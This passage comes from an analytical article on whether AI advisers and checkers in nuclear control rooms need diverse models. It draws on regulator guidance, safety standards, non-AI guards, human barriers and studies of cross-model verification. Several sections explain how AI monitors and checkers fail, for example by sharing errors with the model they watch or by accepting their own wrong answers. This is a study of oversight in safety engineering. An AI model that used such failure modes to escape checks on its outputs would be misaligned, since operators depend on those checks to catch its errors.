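In the simplest approach, the analyst assumes that the failure occurs, with a probability of 1, and calculates how much the plant's risk would rise. A common-cause failure is not risk significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. In that case, standard design and verification are sufficient. An applicant can also use a probability below 1, but has to justify it and show that enough defence in depth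 remains.

One of the NRC's examples resembles the case of an AI adviser. When a plant replaces its old alarm panels with digital ones, a common-cause failure in the new panels leaves the automatic protection intact but may prevent operators from taking an action that the safety analysis depends on. The analyst can assume that the operators always fail to act, or estimate a new probability of human error. A lower probability might be justified if other indicators would still let operators diagnose the problem.

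The same method could be applied to the procedure adviser, here with invented figures. Suppose a serious coolant leak happens once in a thousand years. If the crew follows the wrong procedure, the automatic systems still prevent core damage in all but one case in two hundred. The analyst first assumes that the adviser is always wrong during a leak and that the crew always follows it. The frequency of core damage from this cause is then

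0.001 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.000005 per year

or five in a million, which is five times the limit. Now suppose that simulator trials support a lower figure, because crews with ordinary instruments follow a wrong suggestion only one time in ten. The result falls to 0.5 in a million, half the limit. (The crew's mistakes without the adviser are rare enough to ignore here.) If the figure for large releases is also low enough, the adviser's failure would not be risk significant, and this policy would not require a diverse means on its account.

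This would give Hildebrandt's middle tier the numerical threshold it lacks. The calculation also doesn't require an estimate of how often two models make the same mistake. But it depends heavily on how often crews follow bad advice, which would have to be measured in realistic trials with the actual tool.

The NRC cautions that some plant risk models leave out details of digital systems and how those systems depend on each other, so an AI tool's effects may not appear in the calculation at all. Analysts also have to choose the right failure to model. If an emergency cooling system starts only partly while a display reports that it started fully, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started. Likewise, analysts assessing an AI adviser need to model a convincing wrong answer rather than a blank screen.

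The British regulator, ONR, also accepts a graded approach, but its triggers are simpler. It limits the reliability that an owner can claim for one system. It also generally expects at least two diverse systems for faults that occur more often than once in a thousand years, so frequency matters as well as consequences. The leak in the example is right at that boundary, and a slightly more frequent leak would normally require two diverse systems whatever the risk calculation showed.

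ONR also wants owners to show, where reasonably practicable, that the components of diverse systems do not come from the same subcontractor. Its guide is about engineered equipment, but the same problem can arise with AI. One company may license its model to another, which sells it under a different name, or both may build their models on the same open model. An owner who wanted credit for diversity would have to check for such shared origins.

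### Failure significance and autonomy

The 2024 joint paper comes closest to a nuclear grading scheme made for AI. In it, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC place AI uses on a chart with two axes. One is how significant a failure would be for safety or security. The other is how autonomous the AI is, from tools that inform human decisions to systems that act with little or no human involvement. This gives four regions:

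| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one: the owner may have more flexibility in how to deploy the AI | Region two: people may have less time to respond to a fault, so maintenance and control of changes matter more |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, and need a robust process for doing so | Region four: people may not be able to verify the output in time, so the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm |

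Region three includes tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems, and region four includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. The paper mentions common-cause failure in connection with region three, where the same AI system may serve several reactor sites. A single mistake in a maintenance tool could then weaken safety equipment at all of them, and using separate models within one control room would not prevent this shared failure.

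Low-significance uses of AI can also affect safety indirectly. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system examines maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and put another demand on its protection systems. An owner who asked only whether the safety case credits the AI would miss this effect.

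The procedure adviser is difficult to place on the chart. Regions three and four differ in whether people can check the output within a reasonable time. The adviser only makes suggestions, which points to region three. During a fast-moving leak, however, a supervisor may have to accept or reject a suggestion before comparing it with the instruments. The adviser would then have the main problem of region four, even though a person still makes the decision. A rule that treats all advisory functions alike doesn't account for this, and neither does an owner who reads the chart only by who makes the decision.

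The regulators do not say how to calculate a position on either axis or where one region ends and the next begins. They state that they make no claims in the chart about how to quantify the risk, and that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The chart does not include credit, and a function's region does not determine how diverse its backup has to be.

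The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list diversity, along with redundancy, separation and segregation, among the engineering principles that will probably remain useful for AI. They don't mention running AI functions on different models. They most clearly prefer simplicity, saying that an owner can often manage AI failures best by combining the AI with the simplest technology that will stop an unexpected output from causing harm. This favours a conventional check over a second language model. Where the consequences of failure are high enough, they expect the use of AI to be very hard to justify.

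The paper has less authority than the NRC's review guidance, because the three agencies say it is neither a set of requirements nor official guidance. They also acknowledge that existing nuclear standards "were not written with AI technologies in mind". For an AI tool that helps control-room operators make decisions, they suggest starting from the standards for control rooms, software and classification, then identifying what they don't cover. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), advice from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), finds a similar gap outside the nuclear industry. AI development methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that owners will need other arguments to show that an AI system is safe.

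### Process plants, aircraft and cars

Other industries also make independence a condition for certain safety claims. Their standards differ in what triggers the requirement.

| Standard | What triggers the independence requirement | Does it require different AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511, for process plants such as refineries | The owner counts a safeguard's risk reduction separately from that of other safeguards | No |
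| ARP4754B, for aircraft | The developer relies on separate functions or components to justify less rigorous development of each | No |
| ISO 26262, for cars | The manufacturer splits a safety requirement between two elements so that each can meet a lower level | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, for AI in safety systems | None, because a technical report gives information and sets no requirements | No |

Engineers who use IEC 61511 calculate how much each safeguard reduces a risk. For example, a relief valve might make a burst vessel a thousand times rarer. Engineers can multiply the reductions from two safeguards only if both are independent protection layers, meaning that each works regardless of what caused the fault or whether another layer has failed.

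IEC 61511 also caps the credit for a plant's ordinary control system. The company can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from it, unless it builds the system to the requirements for dedicated safety systems. An AI action checker that catches nine wrong actions in ten also reduces their frequency tenfold. The standard has no rule for AI checkers, but process engineers would regard a tenfold reduction as the most they could claim for equipment without special safety development, and they would still demand independence.

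In aviation, ARP4754B uses development assurance levels, which run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A higher level requires a more rigorous development process. If two parts protect against the same catastrophic failure, the developer may be able to build both to level B instead of level A. To do so, the developer has to show that a mistake in the requirements or development of one part is unlikely to occur in the other.

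ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for cars from A to D, with D the strictest. A manufacturer can split a level D requirement between two elements that each meet level B if an analysis shows that the elements are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same program generally do not qualify, and by the same reasoning, two agents running on the same foundation model would not either.

In all three industries, owners and developers must prove independence only if they choose to make a claim that relies on it. A company need not prove that a safeguard is independent if it doesn't count the safeguard's risk reduction, and a car manufacturer that develops a single element to level D has no split between elements to justify. This supports the narrower meaning of "credited" for AI functions, in which a function is credited if the safety case needs it to succeed. It also suggests an alternative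 to diversity. Aircraft and car developers can instead build one part to a higher standard, but whether anyone can do that for a language model is a separate question.

Standards specific to AI are less developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It divides these uses into levels. At levels A and B, the AI is part of a safety function or helps develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but may affect it indirectly, as the turbine-maintenance tool would. At level D, the developer has separated the AI well enough to prevent any effect on the safety function.

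The boundary between levels C and D resembles the NRC's interconnection condition, because in both schemes an AI tool gets the lightest treatment only if it can't influence something more important. A formatter on its own server might qualify for level D, but an alarm summariser would be harder to place there.

The TS 22440 series, a successor to TR 5469 that is still in development, will include requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists system architectures, methods and processes in the planned scope of Part 1, which developers would use together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as covering all types of AI technology, with specific detail on machine learning. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a set of worked examples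 and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. A rule about when two AI functions need different models would fit naturally among the architecture requirements, but the published scope does not mention one.

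## The view that AI should not be credited at all

An owner can avoid most of the question of model diversity by ensuring that no safety argument relies on an AI function. The AI may still advise operators or even control equipment, but the safety case must hold even if the AI is wrong at any moment. Such a case also holds if every AI function runs on the same model.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the British regulator ONR, gives this view its strongest support. It finds that sufficient confidence in an AI component itself is very unlikely to be feasible, so owners should instead justify the wider system, including the people, instruments and conventional programs around the AI.

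### Why an AI component is hard to credit

Engineers gain confidence in conventional software by specifying what it should do, tracing each requirement to a part of the design and testing the result. Adelard finds that all three steps break down for AI that learns its behaviour from data:

- *Specification.* Owners use AI for tasks that nobody can fully specify. If engineers could write a rule that gave the right procedure for every state of the plant, they could program the rule and would not need a language model.
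- *Tracing.* No identifiable part of a trained model corresponds to a given requirement. Developers who find an error usually can't correct it in isolation, because retraining changes the model's behaviour on other inputs too.
- *Testing.* A conventional program that handles 60 °C and 70 °C correctly will usually handle 65 °C correctly as well, so testers concentrate on boundary values. An AI model can be right about two similar cases and wrong about a third that lies between them.

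CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability, which supports the same conclusion. They infer that it is difficult to trust AI to perform a function "with any level of integrity", and that the design of the surrounding system may have to provide this integrity.

An owner could still measure how often an AI tool makes mistakes, for example by running the action checker on a thousand recorded cases and counting the wrong actions it misses. But the result is a probability of failure on demand only if those cases resemble the real demands, and serious leaks are too rare to provide many real examples. Adelard points out that faults make up a tiny fraction of real plant data, even though the plant often relies most on a safety function during a fault. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but the owner would still have trouble proving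 how often it fails.

How much this matters depends on how reliable the AI is claimed to be. Bye contrasts AI that gives correct answers 94 percent of the time with nuclear process control, which he says requires failure rates of around one in a million. Saying that a checker catches nine in ten wrong actions is a far weaker claim. If the test cases were representative, about 30 successes in a row would support it with 95 percent confidence, while a claim of one failure in a thousand would need about 3,000. For a modest claim, finding representative cases is a bigger problem than finding enough of them. The evidence is therefore stronger against giving AI as much credit as conventional safety software than against giving it any credit.

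### Three ways to justify the wider system

Adelard describes three claims an owner could make about a system that contains AI. An owner can use different claims for different hazards.

The first is that the system can tolerate the AI's failures. For example, an AI tool might choose a pump's speed from a range in which engineers have shown that every setting is safe. A mechanical stop or a conventional program enforces the range, and nothing has to check whether the AI chose well. Adelard notes that a random number generator would pass the same test, so the owner also has to show that the AI does something useful.

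The second claim is that the AI could cause a hazard but other parts of the system prevent it. These may be automatic devices or human supervisors.

The third claim is that the AI removes more risk than it creates, so that the overall risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the standard British regulators apply. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a glove box, a sealed enclosure where workers handle hazardous material. If an AI-controlled machine does the work instead, the workers receive a lower radiation dose, and this benefit may far outweigh a negligible risk that the machine damages the enclosure.

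The first two claims fit the no-credit view well, but the third fits only in some cases. The glove-box workers avoid the radiation as soon as they stop doing the job, even if the machine does it badly. But an owner who argues that an AI leak detector prevents more accidents than it causes is relying on it to find leaks, so the detector is a credited function even if the owner doesn't call it one.

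Diversity can also matter under the third claim. An owner might divide a task among many AI systems so that the failure of one does less harm. Adelard warns that this only helps if the systems fail independently, because a shared fault could disable them all. Training each copy on slightly different data might provide some diversity, but protecting against shared causes of failure, such as incomplete requirements or incorrect training data, may require systems that differ more. This supports the reasoning behind Hildebrandt's rule, at least where an owner relies on several AI systems not failing together.

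### How an independent guard works

An independent guard, also called a safety bag, is a simple non-AI component that blocks or overrides unsafe AI outputs. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue for such designs in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. Unlike Hildebrandt, who works at the same Norwegian institute, they propose arranging the system so that an AI failure cannot lead to a hazard.

They argue that this also lets owners use more capable AI. Developers who must show that the AI itself is safe have to restrict the kind of model or how it learns, but if something else provides the safety, they can use a model whose inner workings nobody understands. For instance, a car's adaptive cruise control can use AI if a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions.

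Suppose a chemical process heats a tank that must stay below 80 °C. A conventional controller has kept it near 50 °C for years by adjusting a cooling-water valve. The owner adds an AI controller that predicts temperature changes and uses less water, and installs a guard that works as follows:

1. *Inputs.* The guard reads the temperature from its own sensors. It uses neither the AI's readings nor the AI's stated confidence.
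2. *Permitted envelope.* The AI may control the valve while the tank is below 65 °C. Engineers set this limit by assuming that the AI does the worst it can, which is to close the valve completely. The tank then warms by at most 2 °C a minute, and the conventional controller needs up to five minutes to stop the rise. The temperature therefore peaks at 75 °C.
3. *Override.* If the tank reaches 65 °C or the guard's sensors disagree, the guard disconnects the AI and gives the valve back to the conventional controller. The AI has no way to reconnect itself.
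4. *Safe state.* The conventional controller brings the tank back to about 50 °C and stays in charge until an engineer has investigated.

The calculation already assumes the worst possible output, so replacing the AI model or adding a second one would not change the peak of 75 °C. The no-credit view is most persuasive here because the owner can assess the guard with established methods and doesn't need to know how often AI models fail together.

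The owner still has to support three claims that Winther and Fredriksen set out for designs of this kind. The guard must detect the problem and hand over control in time. The conventional controller must then be able to keep the tank safe. Neither the AI nor the guard may cause the conventional controller to fail, which could happen if the AI ran on the same computer and used up its memory.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer a plant that also has a separate protection system, such as one that stops the process at 78 °C. The guard then serves mainly to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, so they regard the AI's mistakes as mainly a reliability problem, not a safety problem.

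But even an uncredited AI can affect safety by triggering the guard too often. Suppose the guard fails on one demand in a thousand. If the AI lets the tank reach 65 °C once a month, the guard will fail to act about once in eighty years. The owner can limit this without trusting the AI, for example by disconnecting it for a year after each override. The AI then causes at most one demand a year, so the guard fails to act at most about once in a thousand years.

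Guards also limit what the AI can achieve. The AI might correctly predict that the tank will peak at 67 °C and cool down by itself, but the guard will still disconnect it at 65 °C. A guard works only if the backup can take over in time. If the tank could warm by 20 °C a minute, a five-minute handover would be far too slow, and the owner would need a faster backup or have to do without the AI.

### What a guard cannot check

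The tank's guard works because the temperature alone shows whether the tank is close to danger. The procedure adviser outputs the name of a procedure, and every procedure on the list is right for some situation. A rule-based program cannot check whether the suggestion is correct when the readings are ambiguous, which is when an adviser would be most useful.

Adelard sees this as a general problem. If a conventional system could work out the correct output for every input, the owner would probably install that system instead of the AI.

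There are exceptions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. An AI tool might propose hundreds of designs for a component while a conventional simulation rejects the bad ones. Adelard accepts that such a tool could be justifiable even with a very high failure rate. Similarly, an owner could test a suggested sequence of actions on a computer model of the plant. During a leak, however, the simulation would have to start from the right diagnosis. If it starts from the diagnosis of an adviser that has confused two neighbouring cooling systems, the wrong procedure may appear to work.

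Checking something other than the AI's answer is not much easier. A monitor can check whether the AI is operating in the conditions it was designed for. This is simple when the condition is a temperature range but hard when it is "situations similar to the training data", and Adelard advises owners not to rely heavily on monitors for the harder kind. It also warns against using an AI model's confidence score in reliability calculations, because the score usually comes from the same model and has many of the same weaknesses.

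Adelard also accepts that some AI behaviour may be so complex that only another AI system can monitor it effectively. If the safety case relies on the AI monitor, the monitor is a credited function, and the owner has to ask whether it makes the same mistakes as the AI it monitors, which is the problem that guards were supposed to avoid.

Winther and Fredriksen's argument doesn't resolve this, because they write about AI that controls physical equipment and leave out how people interact with it. For the four control-room functions, which only produce text for people to read, the most obvious remaining barrier is the operator.

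### Crediting the human instead

*Common Cause Failure* reaches a similar conclusion because it is hard to measure how AI agents fail together. Engineers estimate common-cause failures in conventional equipment from records of past failures in similar equipment, but no such records exist for the reasoning errors of language models. The entry therefore gives an owner three options, which the procedure adviser and the action checker can illustrate. As before, suppose the adviser's mistakes lead operators to propose a wrong action on one occasion in a thousand.

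1. The owner credits the checker but makes a cautious assumption, for example that it catches half of the wrong actions instead of nine in ten. A wrong action then gets past it on one occasion in two thousand. Without evidence on shared errors, though, nobody knows whether one half is cautious enough.
2. The owner runs the checker on a different foundation model and presents this as a qualitative defence, without claiming to know how much it reduces shared errors.
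3. The owner gives the checker no credit. The safety case assumes that wrong proposals get past the AI on one occasion in a thousand, and relies on a human as the independent barrier.

*Common Cause Failure* considers the third option the most defensible at present, under which the owner treats all the AI agents as one source of advice, however many there are and whatever models they use. The checker can still run and may well catch mistakes, but it gets no credit in the safety case.

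The system's design needs to support the human barrier. In addition to the approval gate, Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Authority* proposes controls that let operators pause all AI output, hold messages until they are ready to read them, or mute one agent. It argues that operators should keep the final decision even if the AI is demonstrably more accurate on routine tasks, because an undetected AI error could have severe consequences. This argument works only if operators are good at catching the AI's rare errors, since being able to overrule the AI does not help an operator who has no reason to think it is wrong.

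### The consequence for the diversity rule

Under this advice, nothing would currently fall in the top tier of Hildebrandt's rule, but the advice is compatible with the rule. Using different models would be necessary for credit, but not sufficient while nobody can say how much independence it provides. An owner who buys a second model today therefore gains nothing in the safety case. The reason to buy one would be that it catches some errors in practice, which is how the rule's middle tier justifies diversity for advisory functions.

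The top tier would still prevent an owner from claiming credit for two agents on one model. It would also matter again if researchers found a reliable way to measure how often different models fail together. Until then, the rule and the no-credit view differ in practice mostly on advisory functions with severe consequences, such as the procedure adviser during a leak. The rule requires more diversity there, whereas the no-credit view calls for a stronger barrier outside the AI.

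### When the human barrier depends on the AI

An owner who relies on a human doesn't have to estimate how often two AI models fail together, but does have to estimate how often the AI and the human fail together, which may be just as hard.

In the earlier example, crews rarely chose the wrong procedure when working alone, but they followed three in ten of the adviser's wrong suggestions, so they would stop only seven in ten of its errors.

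Experts disagree about whether existing methods can supply a real figure. Adelard points out that human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors in a task, needs an accurate description of the system and clear criteria for success. AI systems often have neither. Bye expects most modern methods to remain usable because they start from the human's role rather than the technology. He may be right about the methods, but analysts would still need data on how people respond to a particular AI tool.

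Supervision works only if operators notice that something is wrong and have time to bring the plant to a safe state. They may not notice a wrong answer that looks plausible. Adelard also asks whether they will have enough time, knowledge and experience, since some owners will install AI to get more work done or to employ less skilled staff. Replacing experienced staff in this way would weaken the supervision that was supposed to make the AI acceptable.

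Skills can also decline among the staff who remain. Adelard expects operators to be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Bye questions whether people who have spent years only monitoring and reviewing will still be able to intervene. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that a person who stops monitoring an AI system because it usually works is no longer an effective backup.

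Supporters of the no-credit view can reply that a human barrier needs its own source of data, just as a guard does. A supervisor who sees only the AI's account of a leak can do little more than judge whether it sounds convincing. If the supervisor can also read the level in each cooling system from ordinary gauges, an AI suggestion that confuses the two systems will conflict with the readings. A second screen would not help if it showed data the same AI had filtered.

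This is a good reply when operators have time to use the separate data. It is weaker for a tool meant to spare them from reading that data. If a crew has ten minutes to respond to a leak and needs eight to go through the alarms, it can check the AI's account but has only two minutes left to act. A larger crew or a better conventional display might solve the problem, and the owner should compare their cost with the AI tool's.

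For some uses of AI, no separate check may be available. Suppose an AI tool predicts pump failures from patterns that no engineer can recognise in thousands of sensor readings. Neither an operator nor a conventional program could tell in advance whether a prediction was right. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that conventional technology may sometimes be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure. If those consequences are severe enough, the no-credit view would probably rule the tool out.

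But the owner could still use the pump tool in a way that tolerates its failures. If the owner keeps the regular inspections and uses the predictions only to schedule extra ones, a missed prediction leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without the tool. If the owner instead cancels regular inspections because the tool has given no warning, the plant's safety depends on the tool, and the safety case has to credit it.

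## The view that one well-verified model can be better than several

A third position on model diversity is that the money for a second model would usually be better spent on the first. On this view, the owner should choose the best model available, test it thoroughly on the plant's own tasks and restrict it to work it does well. This position allows AI some safety credit, but only on evidence about that one model.

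### The argument over software versions

Software engineers had a similar debate about N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs to one specification and the programs vote on the answer. In *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, Hatton (1997) argued that three ordinary programs, any two of which can outvote the third, would be more reliable than one state-of-the-art program built with the same effort. He also expected this advantage to grow as the target reliability rose.

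Hatton accepted that separately written programs often fail together. His case depends on how many times more often an ordinary program fails than a two-out-of-three voting system made of such programs. If that ratio is 19, a single program has to be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to match the voting system, but if it is 2, the program only has to be twice as reliable.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked the ratio of the average program's failure rate to that of the voting systems against two earlier experiments. In the first, with 27 programs, the average program failed on about 7 tests in 10,000, and the voting systems failed about 19 times less often. To imitate better development, they removed the worst programs one at a time. The ratio fell to 7 and then rose unevenly, peaking at 92. In the second experiment, with 20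 programs, the ratio tended to fall as the programs became more reliable. It was 64 where a program failed on 6 tests in 1,000, but only 2 where it failed on 4 in 100,000.

Littlewood and his co-authors acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. But the opposite trends support their conclusion that nobody can tell in advance whether several versions will be the better investment.

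The computer scientist Lui Sha took the other side. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), he almost always preferred to spend the whole budget on one reliable program. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on his, gives the reasoning as a formula. The chance that a program runs for a time *t* without failing is

*e*^(−*kCt*/*E*)

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Halving the effort doubles the failure rate.

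In the slides' example, a program runs for ten years on average before it fails, so it has about a 10 percent chance of failing in its first year. If three versions share the same budget, each lasts only three and a third years on average. Even if they fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail in the first year is about 17 percent, so the single program is more reliable over that year.

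Much of this result comes from the majority vote. If two versions share the budget and one working version is enough, the same formula gives only a 3 percent chance that both fail in the first year. A reactor shutdown system can work this way, because either version can shut the reactor down on its own.

The slides instead recommend pairing a complex program with a much simpler backup that does only what safety requires. If the backup is a tenth as complex and gets half the budget, the chance that both fail in the first year is about 0.4 percent, assuming independent failures and a perfect switch between them. Sha's argument therefore supports adding an independent backup at least as much as it supports relying on one complex program.

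### What a second model costs

The budget argument applies differently to AI because plant owners buy foundation models ready-made. Buying a second model doesn't reduce the resources spent on training the first, but the owner has to split the budget for testing, integration and upkeep between them.

Nuclear AI Wiki lists several drawbacks of using more than one model. Each model may need its own infrastructure and instructions, and staff have to learn to recognise the ways each one fails. A standard interface can make it easier to connect different models to the plant's databases, but it does not make them behave alike. The same instruction may lead one model to quote a procedure word for word and another to paraphrase it.

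Each model update adds work because plants use change control, a formal process for reviewing and approving modifications, and every new version would have to go through it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a cautious approach that treats a changed program as a new one and ignores its earlier record. Claiming at most one failure in a thousand demands, at 99 percent confidence, then requires a new test of about 4,600 failure-free demands. If a supplier updates its model four times a year, the owner has to run this test four times a year, or eight times with two such suppliers. With two models, every update also makes the owner's figures on how often they err together out of date. An owner who can keep a fixed copy of each model avoids most of this work but misses the improvements.

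Diversity can also interfere with other safety measures. Boeing decided against different software versions for its 777 because they would have required it to restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in requirements. Airbus used different versions in several aircraft, although their certification did not depend on it.

Finally, if an owner already uses the best model for a task, any model they add will be no better. Littlewood and his co-authors show that when one development method is much worse than another, a pair of programs with one from each method can fail more often than a pair from the better method, even though the mixed pair is more diverse.

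### A strong checker paired with a weaker one

Whether a weaker second model helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. In an invented example, a plant's operators propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. The plant uses a strong action checker and stops any action it flags. The checker misses 10 of the wrong actions and flags 1,000 of the right ones.

The owner adds a weaker checker that runs on a different model. It misses 30 wrong actions and flags 5,000 right ones. Both checkers miss the same 6 wrong actions and flag the same 500 right ones. The strong checker catches 24 wrong actions that the weaker one misses, and the weaker one catches 4 that the strong one misses, so they disagree about 28 wrong actions.

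| Arrangement | Wrong actions that get through, out of 100 | Effect on right actions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong checker alone | 10 | 1,000 needless stops |
| Either checker can stop the action | 6 | 5,500 needless stops |
| A person settles disagreements and lets through one wrong action in ten | About 9 | 500 needless stops and 5,000 reviews |
| A person settles disagreements and lets through one wrong action in five | About 12 | 500 needless stops and 5,000 reviews |
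| The two checkers vote with a third that always agrees with the weaker one | 30 | 5,000 needless stops |

If either checker can stop the action, adding the weaker one can only reduce the number of missed errors, but it also causes 4,500 more needless stops. These may be acceptable when waiting is harmless, though during a leak, a delay in closing the right valve could cause damage.

Human review avoids most of the needless stops, but the reviewer has to look at about 180 disagreements for every one that involves a wrong action. Reviewers who expect false alarms may start to approve actions too easily, and may then overrule correct objections from the strong checker. In this example, the second checker improves safety only if the reviewer lets through fewer than 4 of the 28 disputed wrong actions.

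Two checkers cannot settle a disagreement by voting, so the owner needs a third. If the third is built on the same base model as the weaker one and always agrees with it, the weaker model decides every vote. The plant then misses three times as many wrong actions as with the strong checker alone. *RAL2M* (2026) describes the same danger in groups of language models, where simple voting often adds little to the strongest model and several weaker models that make similar mistakes can outvote it.

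A resolver is the person, program or other model that settles a disagreement between two checkers. Both answers pass through it, so a fault in the resolver can defeat both checkers. Letting either checker stop the action avoids this problem, because neither needs the other's answer.

A resolver is hardest to build when the outputs are free text. Two procedure advisers may give the same advice in different words, or write nearly identical sentences that name different valves. An owner might use a language model to decide whether the answers agree. If one of the advisers uses the same model, the comparison may repeat that adviser's error and reject the other answer. Limiting each output to a fixed choice, such as a procedure number, lets a simple program compare them.

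### Same-model and cross-model checking at equal cost

Experiments with language models support the one-model view in some tasks but not in others. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested it on general instructions. For each instruction, they collected six answers and had another model combine them into one, which an automated judge compared with a reference answer. After an adjustment for length, the combined answers won 65.7 percent of comparisons when all six answers came from the strongest model, and 59.1 percent when they came from six different models. Alone, the strongest model won 53.1 percent and the weakest won 25.4 percent, so the weaker models probably made the combined answers worse.

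Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, seem to find the opposite. They report that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. However, they used small models, and they also count agents with different instructions or tools as diverse. They compared a mixture of three models with the average of the single models, whereas Li and colleagues compared theirs with the best single model. An owner who can identify the best model in advance should compare a mixture with that model.

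Both experiments measured the quality of answers. An owner choosing an action checker needs to know how well one model finds another's mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, comes closest to testing this at equal cost. A language model produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each received five planted errors. Song then compared pairs of reviews:

- Two reviews by the original model, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7 percent).
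- One review by the original model and one by a leading model from another developer found 85 (56.7 percent).
- Two reviews by the outside model did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 items with complete results, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gain over the original model may therefore come as much from the outside model's ability as from its difference. A cheaper outside model scored no better than the original, which fits the warning about weak second checkers.

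Song's results are tentative. The mixed and same-model pairs did the same number of reviews but may not have used the same amount of computing. The figures above also come from one of the more favourable combinations of runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 percent of the errors, and same-model pairs found between 30.0 and 42.7 percent. The scoring program may also have missed some correct findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and most of the original model's reviews in the main comparison were in English.

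Checking by a different model also worked better in larger experiments, although they did not equalise the cost. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was right if a checker had accepted it. This gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, so choosing a better model does not automatically make self-checking safer.

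*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar bias when models check answers to questions about medical images. Each of six models accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was overall.

In reply, supporters of the one-model view can cite *VeriHarness* (2026), which explains that a model can catch its own mistakes if the second run has a narrower task or better evidence. The second run might look up one disputed fact, repeat one calculation or investigate why several attempts gave different answers. The action checker, for example, could retrieve the valve's entry in the equipment database before judging the action, though this might not help if the model misinterprets the entry.

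Overall, the evidence supports using the best model to produce answers and a different model of similar strength to check them. It gives little support for adding a weaker model only because it is different.

### Why exhaustive testing is out of reach

The strongest regulatory support for relying on one design is that the NRC lets applicants rule out a common-cause failure through testing alone, without adding a diverse system. The tests have to cover:

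- every possible combination and sequence of inputs, including the full range of analogue readings and defined values outside that range;
- every logic path the program can follow;
- every change between operating modes;
- the correctness of every output, judged against test cases set in advance.

The tested system must also accurately represent the one the plant installs.

A simple device can pass by being tested on every possible input. One with three on-off inputs and no memory has only eight combinations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of twenty tokens. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list all the sensible ones, and a control-room tool would read far longer messages.

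Testing every logic path would do little to verify a language model. In conventional software, different cases often follow different branches, so a tester can look for branches that no test has reached. A typical language model performs much the same sequence of calculations for every input, and its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, so a few tests could run all the code and reveal almost nothing about the model's answers. Judging the outputs is also difficult because a question can have many acceptable answers, and one correct answer does not guarantee that the next run will be correct.

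An owner could restrict the inputs to a short form with a few fixed choices. But if there are few enough combinations to test them all, the owner can store the approved answers in a table and remove the model.

The NRC also accepts other measures that an applicant can justify, so an owner could propose testing the model on a large sample of realistic cases and strictly limiting its use. This could support a modest reliability claim for one function. It would not rule out a rare defect that affects several functions on the same model, so it cannot replace diversity where the safety case relies on one function to catch another's mistakes.

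### Verification and diversity as complements

Defenders of diversity reply that an owner needs both testing and diversity, because they deal with different errors. Testing finds frequent faults first, and each further round tends to find fewer and rarer ones. Littlewood and his co-authors cite data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the known faults each appeared only once in 5,000 years of operation. A second version can protect against such faults even if nobody finds them. In an experiment they describe, a second version masked about 70 percent of the first version's failures. Testing one version enough to achieve the same improvement might have cost more than writing the second.

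A second model can also reduce the work of verification. The owner can run both models on thousands of recorded plant situations and have engineers examine the cases where they disagree. Only the better model then goes into the control room, so the plant needs no resolver during operation. This method misses errors that both models make. The owner also has to repeat it after updates, but can do so without time pressure.

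The case for a single model is strongest for uncredited functions whose errors are visible and reversible. Bye's example of engineers searching reports of past events at their desks is one such case. If each result links to the original report, the engineers can see whether it is relevant, and a poor result wastes a few minutes. How well the model usually performs matters most here, and Li and colleagues also measured this. The engineers notice many of the model's mistakes in normal use and can improve its instructions. A second model would add little safety and would need its own updates.

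The shift-log formatter belongs in the same group only if its errors are visible too. An owner could make them visible by showing the operator's original notes beside the formatted log and asking the operator to approve it. The action checker is different because its most serious error is failing to object, which looks exactly like a correct approval.

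## Whether different AI models fail independently

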